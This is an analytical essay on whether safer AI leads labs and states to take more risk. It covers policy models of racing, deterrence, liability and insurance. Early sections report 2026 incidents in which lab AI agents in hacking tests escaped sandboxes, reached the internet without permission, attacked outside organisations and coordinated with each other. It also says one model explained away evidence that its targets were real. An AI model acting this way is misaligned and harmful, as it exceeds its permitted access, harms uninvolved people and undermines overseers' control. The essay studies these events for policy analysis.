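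The missing safeguards probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce its agents' tendency to break into systems during the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both claims come from the companies. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could check such a claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

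#### The case for a plain mistake

In their reports, the labs don't identify any safety measure that led someone to take more risk. Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025, and nothing in its account suggests that it began testing more dangerous models because it had acquired a better sandbox. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this either.

In Irregular's tests, the sandbox didn't do what the labs thought it did. Like the painted crosswalk, it gave a false sense of security, so the harm that followed isn't displacement in the strict sense. The same contractor also made similar mistakes for two competing labs, which suggests carelessness in setting up the tests more than either lab's appetite for risk.

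The risk could also have grown without anyone becoming bolder. A sandbox that can contain one model may not contain a more capable one, and the labs may have kept testing as before without noticing how much more capable their models had become. Anthropic had concluded by April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, complicate the argument further. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. It also tested OpenAI's agents. Some of the agents in its tests directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organizations, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. At least one careful tester was therefore willing to reduce safeguards without believing that the environment was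 sealed, and perhaps the labs would have been willing to do the same.

#### OpenAI's restart in July

OpenAI's actions in the weeks before the attack are the most suggestive evidence for risk compensation. On May 26, agents got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On June 27, an alert led staff to suspicious activity in a hacking test, but they advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a software service in its research environment. It shut down the service, made repairs over two days, and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

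OpenAI would presumably have paused the tests for longer if it hadn't thought the repairs were good enough. If so, a safety measure led it to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result. But this is a weaker example than a driver who speeds up, because OpenAI seems only to have resumed the kind of testing it was doing before.

OpenAI may also have restarted because it didn't understand what had gone wrong. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' communication with one another. It doesn't say who approved the restart or how safe they thought the repaired sandbox was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it restarted because it trusted the repairs or because it didn't understand the danger.

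#### What better alignment would have changed

Anthropic has changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. It later concluded that it had given those statements too much weight, and that Claude had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its task recklessly.

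OpenAI's tests put extra pressure on its agents to attack outsiders by including tasks that no model has ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that accepted failure on an impossible task would have had no reason to attack anyone.

Better alignment could therefore protect outsiders even when a sandbox fails. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. The improvement would also help outsiders less if labs responded by monitoring their tests less closely. So far, labs have monitored them more closely, but they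 are also under unusual scrutiny.

The labs ran the tests, and outsiders in Australia, Germany, Poland and the United States bore some of the harm, even if every incident was an honest mistake. It is still uncertain how many outsiders were affected. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), and it expected its search to take months. Because so few victims noticed the agents on their own, the count depends mostly on how thoroughly the labs search their own records.

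## What a state's confidence in alignment would mean for rivals and other countries

OpenAI's agents harmed organizations in several countries by doing things OpenAI didn't want. A government with a far more powerful system could harm other countries even if the system did exactly what the government wanted. Its rivals therefore have reason to worry about even an alignment advance that works perfectly.

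### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe two fears a state would have if a rival came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might use the system to dominate other states, perhaps by developing weapons that make their nuclear arsenals useless. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the state to sabotage the project before either can happen.

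The state could begin by spying on the developers and secretly corrupting the system's training. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy because data centers are large and hard to protect. If every major power knows this, none should try to get far ahead of the others, much as fear of nuclear retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. The researchers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

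Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They think a state that ran one at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best existing safeguards. But the state might also gain a large lead over everyone else, and officials who dread falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of disaster. Unless states coordinate, they write, whether a state starts a recursion depends on how likely a loss of control is. An alignment advance could therefore lead a government to start a project it had previously considered too dangerous.

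The advance would do less to reassure a rival. It makes a loss of control less likely, which is good for both sides, but a system that reliably obeys its government is also a better weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Publishing evidence that the alignment method works might not help either, because it would also show that the government can use the system as a weapon.

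### A project that becomes safe enough to start

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 20 if its AI project succeeds and loses 100 if it loses control. At a 20 percent risk of losing control, the state would lose 4 on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100), so it holds back. Then its researchers find an alignment method that cuts the risk to 10 percent. The state would now gain 8 on average, so it goes ahead.

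A rival also loses 100 if the state loses control, and loses 60 if the state succeeds and dominates it. An uninvolved country loses 100 if the state loses control and is unaffected otherwise. The table shows each country's average gain or loss.

| What the state does | Developing state | Rival | Uninvolved country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes ahead at a 10% risk | +8 | −64 | −10 |
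| Goes ahead at a 20% risk, believing it is 10% | −4 | −68 | −20 |
| Goes ahead with no risk of losing control | +20 | −60 | 0 |

Most of the rival's loss comes from the project's success. Of the 64 it loses at a 10 percent risk, 54 comes from the chance of being dominated, and perfect alignment would still leave it 60 worse off. The uninvolved country would be as safe with perfect alignment as with no project. It is harmed only because the advance is incomplete, which leaves it in the "dangerous valley" described earlier.

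If the advance is an illusion and the risk is still 20 percent, the uninvolved country's expected loss doubles, while the rival's rises only from 64 to 68, because the rival would have lost heavily even if the method had worked. An ally of the developing state that doesn't expect to be dominated is in about the same position as the uninvolved country. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion.

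All of these losses assume that the state would hold back without the advance. If it would have gone ahead anyway at a 20 percent risk, the same advance helps everyone: the developing state gains 12, the uninvolved country 10 and the rival 4. The rival gains least because whenever the advance prevents a loss of control, the rival is dominated instead.

A state might well go ahead anyway if it thought its rival would otherwise build the system. Suppose the two states have the same stakes, and the rival would run a 20 percent risk of losing control. The state would then lose 68 on average by holding back, so it would prefer to go ahead at any risk below about 73 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." Such a state has already started, so an alignment advance can't affect that decision, but it can make the project less dangerous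 for everyone.

Confidence in alignment is therefore most likely to hurt other countries when a government is holding back because it fears its own AI system. As with firms, an advance in alignment could also restart a race that several states had stopped out of fear.

### Which harms a state can shift onto others

The example assumes that a loss of control hurts every country equally, which is true only of the worst disasters. The table sorts harms by whether the state building the AI would suffer them too.

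| Harm | Does the developing state suffer it? | Who else suffers it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global loss of control | Yes, as much as anyone | Every country |
| Regional accident | Often not | People near the accident |
| Misuse abroad | Sometimes | Whoever the misusers target |
| Domination | No, it gains power | Rivals, and perhaps other states |

A state developing AI can't shift a global catastrophe onto others, because its own people would die too. This limits the comparison with belted drivers and gives the state a selfish reason to stop. In the example, the state holds back if the risk is above about 17 percent, whereas a driver who cares only about herself never slows down for the pedestrian's sake.

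That reason may still be too weak to protect everyone else. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore about 96 percent of the deaths if an AI system killed everyone. It would try hard to avoid the catastrophe, but it might accept a 10 percent risk for a benefit that went mostly to Americans, while a country that gained nothing would not want to accept any risk.

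Regional accidents are much easier to shift onto others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, gives the example of an AI adviser that misreads intelligence data, concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. If the resulting war were fought in a third country, the state that trusted the adviser might lose few of its own people. Governments have shifted danger this way before, by bombing from a safe height and testing nuclear weapons far from home. Better alignment would make such mistakes less likely each time a government used an AI weapon, but as with drones, governments might use the weapons more often.

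Misuse abroad can begin with a theft. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen cyberweapons from the American government and used them, endangering people around the world. Alignment alone offers little protection, because a system that faithfully follows instructions may also follow a thief's. If confidence in alignment leads a state to build a more powerful system without guarding it better, anyone who steals it gets a more powerful tool.

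Domination is the harm that a state can shift most completely, because it falls entirely on others and benefits the state that causes it. But AI may not make domination possible. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off the internet. If he is right, the rival might lose 20 instead of 60 if the state succeeds, and its expected loss at a 10 percent risk would be 28 instead of 64.

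But the rival will act on what it believes. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders who think another state is about to gain the ability to disarm them may attack, even if this is technically unrealistic.

### Safer technology in a race between states

Stafford and colleagues come closest to modeling how an advance in alignment would affect relations between states. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. At any time, each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but is the most likely to cause a disaster for both.

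In one example, one of two states is ahead and they are not very hostile to each other. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can settle on not using it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they may use it only if the state that is behind catches up. Below about 17 percent, both use it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 percent to 16 can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states that had been holding back start using it. Once both use it at every stage, further improvements make the race safer.

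Hostile states use the most powerful version of an AI system even when it is riskier, so making that version safer is more likely to reduce the total danger. An alignment advance is therefore more likely to backfire between countries that get along fairly well. Good relations are still valuable, because in this model more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it, and when more than two states were racing. Their model assumes that a state eventually learns to use the technology with no risk, which may never be true of superintelligence, but the results were similar without that assumption.

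Fully autonomous weapons may be a real example. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding such weapons for fear that they would kill civilians by mistake or escalate a crisis. If the weapons became somewhat safer, governments might start using them while serious risks remained. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially. They could also try to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead.

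#### Free safety and cheaper safety

An alignment method can make a system safer without reducing its performance, or it can reduce how much performance a developer gives up for safety. The difference matters a great deal in the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance by one unit, which makes it less likely to win. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally.

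Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations can be used to work out the effect of an alignment advance, though they don't study one themselves. In the simplest version of their model, neither state knows how capable it is. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.6, and a new method then gives each an extra 0.2 without slowing it down. The risk would fall from 40 to 20 percent if they changed nothing else, but each state has the same reasons as before to trade safety for speed. Both cut the level they choose to 0.4, and the risk returns to 40 percent. Neither state is more likely to win, since both have sped up equally.

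Suppose instead that the method reduces the performance lost per unit of safety by 25 percent. Both states then raise their safety level to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 percent. In a race, other countries may therefore benefit more from research that makes safe systems cheaper or more useful than from an extra safeguard that developers can trade away for performance. A real method would probably do both to some extent.

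The race also depends on what each state knows about the other. When a small lead is enough to win, states that know they are close cut back sharply on safety. Secrecy can be dangerous too, because a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may rush to catch up. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The United States, which already believed it was behind, quickly built more of its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

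A government that boasts about an alignment breakthrough could get a similar response. Its rival may have no way to check the claim, and may decide that waiting for a breakthrough of its own is too risky.

### Sharing alignment methods

Sharing a safety method might prevent such a response. Unlike a weapon, a way to keep AI systems under control can be valuable to a country even when its rival also has it, because an accident in either country would harm both. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) take as a precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries with nuclear weapons agreed to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs. A leading AI power could similarly share its safety methods with countries that agreed not to race.

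Sharing an alignment method without such an agreement can raise the risk of disaster. In the race modeled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, suppose both states know who is ahead and even the smallest advantage decides the winner. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the states' enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. An alignment method that gives the leader an extra 0.1 of safety without slowing it down has the same effect as lengthening its lead by 0.1. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.7, which cuts the risk to 30 percent. If it gives the method to its rival, its lead shrinks back to 0.25 and the risk returns to 50 percent.

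This is an extreme case, and real races are rarely so easy to decide. Sharing is also much more attractive if the rival would otherwise deploy a system it can't control. But the example shows why a government might hesitate to share even a method that could save its own citizens.

Alignment could also help a state make promises that its rivals believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could specify that its AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build replacements that lack this rule. A better alignment method would make the promise more reliable, and could reduce a rival's fear of domination as well as its fear of an accident. But the rival would need to inspect the systems, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself.

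### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

If a state's AI project endangers its rivals, the threat of sabotage shifts some of the harm back onto the state. In the earlier example, the project is worth 8 to the state at a 10 percent risk of losing control. Suppose the state also expects a 25 percent chance of sabotage, which would stop the project and leave the state with a loss of 30. The project's average value drops to −1.5, so the state holds back.

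But if another alignment advance cuts the risk of losing control to 5 percent, the project is worth 14 without the threat and 3 with it, so the state goes ahead. A threat that deters a government worried about losing control may therefore fail once that government becomes more confident, and rivals may have to threaten worse attacks as alignment improves.

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give MAIM about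 a 25 percent chance of working as predicted.

Better alignment would hardly affect China's reason to attack. Delaney notes that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both countries, which for China would be no better than American domination. Better alignment could, however, make the United States less willing to back down. Delaney suggests that an American government could avoid looking weak by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. A government that had just announced that its systems were safe could hardly use that excuse.

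#### Red lines that are hard to see

A country knows when a nuclear missile has been launched at it, but AI progress has no comparable moment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a state could move toward superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. They also doubt that threats of sabotage would be credible, because an attack might not work and might provoke a much worse response. In 2018, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

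Rivals may also misjudge how advanced a project is. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Spies can look for chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and be far harder to notice. He cites as an example DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

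A government's confidence in alignment would be even harder to observe, because officials can decide that a system is safe without changing anything at a data center. A rival could attack a project that the government had already decided not to finish, or fail to notice that the government had changed its mind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. The United States hasn't said precisely which cyberattack would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning before anyone fired a missile. In their view, many of the dangers that critics attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

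Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to discuss sabotage wouldn't make states stop considering it. They doubt that a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected strong resistance, and they argue that even if it did, it would have to spend money protecting its data centers instead of improving its AI. But this argument works better for a government that is unsure whether to continue than for one that thinks it has solved alignment and is close to winning.

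#### The danger to everyone else

Uninvolved countries can't count on a rival's sabotage to protect them, because the rival will consider only its own losses. Suppose sabotage is certain to stop the project in the example but has a 20 percent chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 200. The rival attacks because its expected loss is 40 if it does and 64 if it lets the project continue. If an uninvolved country would lose 100 in the war, its expected loss rises from 10 to 20. The alignment advance has then put that country in danger from both the project and the attempt to stop it.

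Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this danger by building data centers far from cities and agreeing in advance on how sabotage might escalate. Remote data centers would leave fewer people close to a missile strike, but they would do much less to protect other countries if the fighting spread. The most extreme attack on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Such an attack could easily lead to a nuclear war.

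Delaney still recommends more alignment research, whether or not one favors MAIM. If two powers agreed to slow down, better methods would shorten the pause they needed. If one raced ahead anyway, better methods would make it less likely to lose control of its AI.

### What governments have said and done

Countries that don't build frontier AI have recognized that its dangers can reach them. Chile, Kenya and Rwanda, along with the United States and China, were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems and called many of the risks "inherently international in nature." But it didn't specify how much risk a developing state may impose on others, or who should pay for any resulting harm. Australia faced a much smaller version of this problem after OpenAI's agents got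 into its government websites.

The United States and China took a step toward managing the risk between them in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

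An incident channel is most useful after an accident. If an American system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call could keep China from mistaking the accident for an act of war. The channel would do much less to prevent domination, because reporting accidents doesn't limit what either side builds. It also connects only two governments, so other countries would have to rely on one of them to pass on a warning.

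A few days after the summit, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). If his government isn't holding AI back for fear of losing control, an advance in alignment couldn't make it much less cautious and would mostly make other countries safer. But a speech about industry isn't good evidence of how a government would treat a dangerous military system.

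There is no direct evidence yet that a state has started an AI project, or deployed a system it had held back, because of an alignment advance. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent, since it went ahead after reassuring calculations about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But Emery-Xu and colleagues say the Americans were willing to take risks partly because they feared a German bomb, so the project might have continued even if the calculations had been less reassuring.

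Governments usually keep decisions about dangerous military systems secret. If an advance in alignment changed such a decision, other countries might not learn of it until long after they had borne the risk.

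## Rules that make risk-takers bear the harm they cause

An alignment advance is most likely to hurt outsiders when the lab or state using it can ignore much of the harm. Governments can make the lab or state pay for that harm, or they can limit the dangerous activity directly. Both approaches have helped with smelters and cars. AI is harder to regulate in these ways because the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns, and many of the victims would live in other countries.

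### Paying for harm even when careful

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove *negligence*, meaning that whoever caused the harm took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under *strict liability*, whoever caused the harm pays even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. He thinks courts should also apply strict liability to frontier AI.

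Courts can judge how carefully someone carried out an activity much more easily than whether she did too much of it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell used this point to argue for strict liability.

Suppose a lab can run up to five hacking tests, worth 20, 15, 10, 5 and 3 to it. Without monitoring, each test causes outsiders an average of 10 in harm. Monitoring costs the lab 2 per test and cuts that harm to 4. Under a negligence rule, the lab is liable only if it fails to take reasonable care, which here means monitoring. It therefore monitors its tests and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It runs all five tests, because even the least valuable is worth more to the lab than monitoring costs.

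Under strict liability, each test costs the lab 6, including the harm, so it runs only three. The two tests it drops were together worth 8 to the lab but cost 12 in monitoring and harm. Outsiders' expected harm falls from 20 to 12, and the lab compensates them for the remaining harm. A negligence rule could not have stopped those two tests, because the lab would have run them carefully.

Strict liability could also keep a lab out of the "dangerous valley." In the earlier example, the developer would deploy a system if the chance of catastrophe was below 25 percent, because it counted only its own loss of 400 and not the 2,000 that everyone else would lose. If it also had to pay for those losses, it would deploy only below about 4 percent. An alignment advance that cut the chance from 40 to 15 percent would no longer lead it to release a dangerous system.

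Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises the concern that strict liability could slow the development of a strategically important industry. In this example, it would prevent some worthwhile deployments. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the system is worth deploying if the chance of harm is below about 8 percent, but the developer will deploy it only below 4 percent because it would pay for all of the harm and receive only half of the benefit.

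There is some evidence from driving that liability changes behavior. Starting in the 1970s, many American states adopted no-fault laws, which made drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and limited their right to sue the other driver. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Cohen and Dehejia estimated that this reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. But an earlier RAND study by David Loughran found no effect on fatal accidents, so the size of the response is uncertain.

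### When a firm can't pay for the harm

Strict liability works only if the firm can pay the damages. If the developer's own loss of 400 is everything it has, no court can collect another 2,000, and the developer will again deploy the system at any chance of harm below 25 percent. Weil makes the same point in Noema about a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care about further harm.

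*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts make firms pay before a catastrophe happens, when a smaller accident shows that they have been risking one. The firm would compensate the accident's victims and also pay punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose releasing a system creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion more than the firm can pay, and a 10 percent chance of a near miss that does $10 million of damage. The uncovered harm from the catastrophe averages $1 billion. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the firm would pay an extra $1 billion on average, which matches the uncovered harm, and it would pay while still solvent.

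American courts could hardly make such an award today. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, says that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. Because that limit comes from the Constitution, a statute might not be enough to remove it.

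The proposal also depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the court would have to award $100 billion, which could bankrupt the firm by itself. Weil concedes that liability deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. Liability would do little about an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

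Liability could also encourage companies to eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely, as Weil agreed in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base punitive damages mainly on accidents whose prevention would also help prevent the catastrophe.

Many of the incidents of 2026 became known only when labs searched their own records. A lab that expected to owe billions of dollars for each incident would have much less reason to search. The proposal would therefore need a duty to look for incidents and report them, and a penalty for concealment harsher than the punitive damages.

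Courts would also have to estimate how close an incident came to a catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face did modest visible damage. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance that a similar failure would kill many people, and the award would vary by the same factor.

Weil still thinks liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Liability has the advantage that regulators don't have to know which safeguard is best, because the firm has its own reason to find out. But Weil's concession about disasters without warning supports his opponents' view where the stakes are highest.

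### Insurance and shared funds

A government can also require firms to buy insurance before they do anything dangerous. Weil favors insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The firm would then pay for some of the risk in advance, and an insurer that could lose billions would want to inspect the firm's safeguards.

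Insurance can make a firm less careful if the premium doesn't depend on how the firm behaves. Cohen and Dehejia found that insuring more drivers, as many states did by making car insurance compulsory, led to more traffic deaths. Setting the right premium is especially hard for AI catastrophes, because insurers have no past claims to study. Tran reports that insurers have begun to cover losses from AI errors such as chatbots' false statements, but these are mostly small losses that insurers can learn to price.

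Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. American companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could ruin them and private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the insurance that was available, about $60 million, and the government promised to cover another $500 million. The Act capped the operators' total liability at the combined amount, about $560 million.

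Nuclear plant operators now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any costs above that total.

The shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, and since 1979 American nuclear companies have inspected one another's plants through a joint institute. But the industry's liability is capped, so the public bears any losses above the cap, and the industry's share shrinks as those losses grow. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion, including about 8 trillion yen to dismantle the plant. If an American accident caused outsiders losses equal to the rest, the fund would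 cover only about a seventh of them.

Removing the cap wouldn't solve the problem. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, but the company that ran Fukushima couldn't pay the claims without government money.

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a fund for AI accidents would have far fewer members than the one for American nuclear reactors, which number more than 90. More than 100 banking organizations shared the cost of the 2023 bank failures. If several labs relied on the same flawed alignment method, they could also need the money at the same time.

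Tran worries that a fund with government backing would make the public cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. Nuclear treaties also make the reactor operator responsible for all the harm, so victims know whom to sue. With AI, one company may build a model, a second may modify it and a third may use it. Tran points out that the smaller companies may be unable to pay, which is a good reason to make the original developer responsible for dangers that come from the model itself. Holding the developer responsible would be harder to justify if someone else had removed its safeguards.

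### When the victims live abroad

An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a foreign bribery scandal. He didn't sue, but Tran uses the case to show how quickly even a small dispute raises questions about which country's courts and laws apply. When the harm is larger, the victim's government can bring a claim against the country where the harm originated.

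In the classic example, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the United States. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and an international tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another country when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions.

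If the same principle applied to AI, a government would have to pay when a private lab did serious damage abroad, and might have to restrict what the lab did next. But the tribunal could act only because Canada had agreed to arbitration. The smelter was also easy to identify, whereas Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) cover lawful activities that could do significant physical harm in another country, even if a disaster is unlikely. Before such an activity begins, the host government would have to authorize it, assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries in danger. The United States might therefore have to license a dangerous AI training run and warn other countries about it.

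The word "physical" could exclude many AI harms. The articles would clearly cover an agent that opened a foreign dam, but might not cover one that copied private data. They also don't cover harm in places that belong to no state, such as the high seas (Institut de Droit International, 2023). The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly took note of them. As of 2015, the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them.

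The 1972 Space Liability Convention is much stricter. It requires a country that launches a satellite to pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the country was, and even if a private company owns it. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about a fifth of what Canada had spent.

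Such a small bill was unlikely to change Soviet behavior. The Soviet Union paused launches of this type of satellite and redesigned it so that the reactor core would separate and burn up in the atmosphere. This safety improvement helped it resume launches in 1980, before it had paid Canada, but the satellites still endangered other countries, and another reactor core fell from orbit in 1983.

A similar treaty for AI would make a country pay for harm from any system built there, which would give its government a strong reason to supervise labs. But countries would have to agree on where a system came from. This is harder for AI than for satellites, which have a launch site, because a lab can train a model in one country and customers can modify and run it in others.

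The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would probably fall outside all three sets of rules. The harm may not have been serious enough for the Trail Smelter principle or physical enough for the 2001 articles, and the space convention covers only injuries and damage to property.

Existing law is clearer when a government runs the dangerous system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that if an army or another state body deploys an AI system, the system's conduct counts as the state's own, so a government can't escape responsibility by saying that no human chose the target. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private lab does, so other countries would usually have to show that the state had failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

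Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this duty already exists for AI that might threaten human survival. They base it on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. If they are right, a state can break international law by failing to regulate a lab before any accident happens. But this is an ambitious reading of the law, and lawyers still dispute the scope of the precautionary principle.

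After an accident, a state's responsibility would depend largely on whether it should have foreseen the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Before 2026, the American government could plausibly have said that it didn't expect AI agents to escape from tests and attack foreign computers, but that would be much harder to say now.

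### Limiting the activity itself

A liability rule works only if someone notices the harm, proves who caused it and collects the money. A limit on the activity avoids most of these difficulties. If a driver already travels at the speed limit and the police enforce it, she can't respond to the protection of a seat belt by driving faster.

London introduced hundreds of 20-mile-per-hour zones, usually with speed humps that made it uncomfortable to drive faster. Grundy and colleagues, in *Effect of 20 mph Traffic Speed Zones on Road Injuries in London* (2009), estimated that the zones reduced road casualties by about 42 percent after allowing for the general downward trend. Casualties on nearby streets also fell slightly, which suggests that the zones hadn't just moved the accidents elsewhere.

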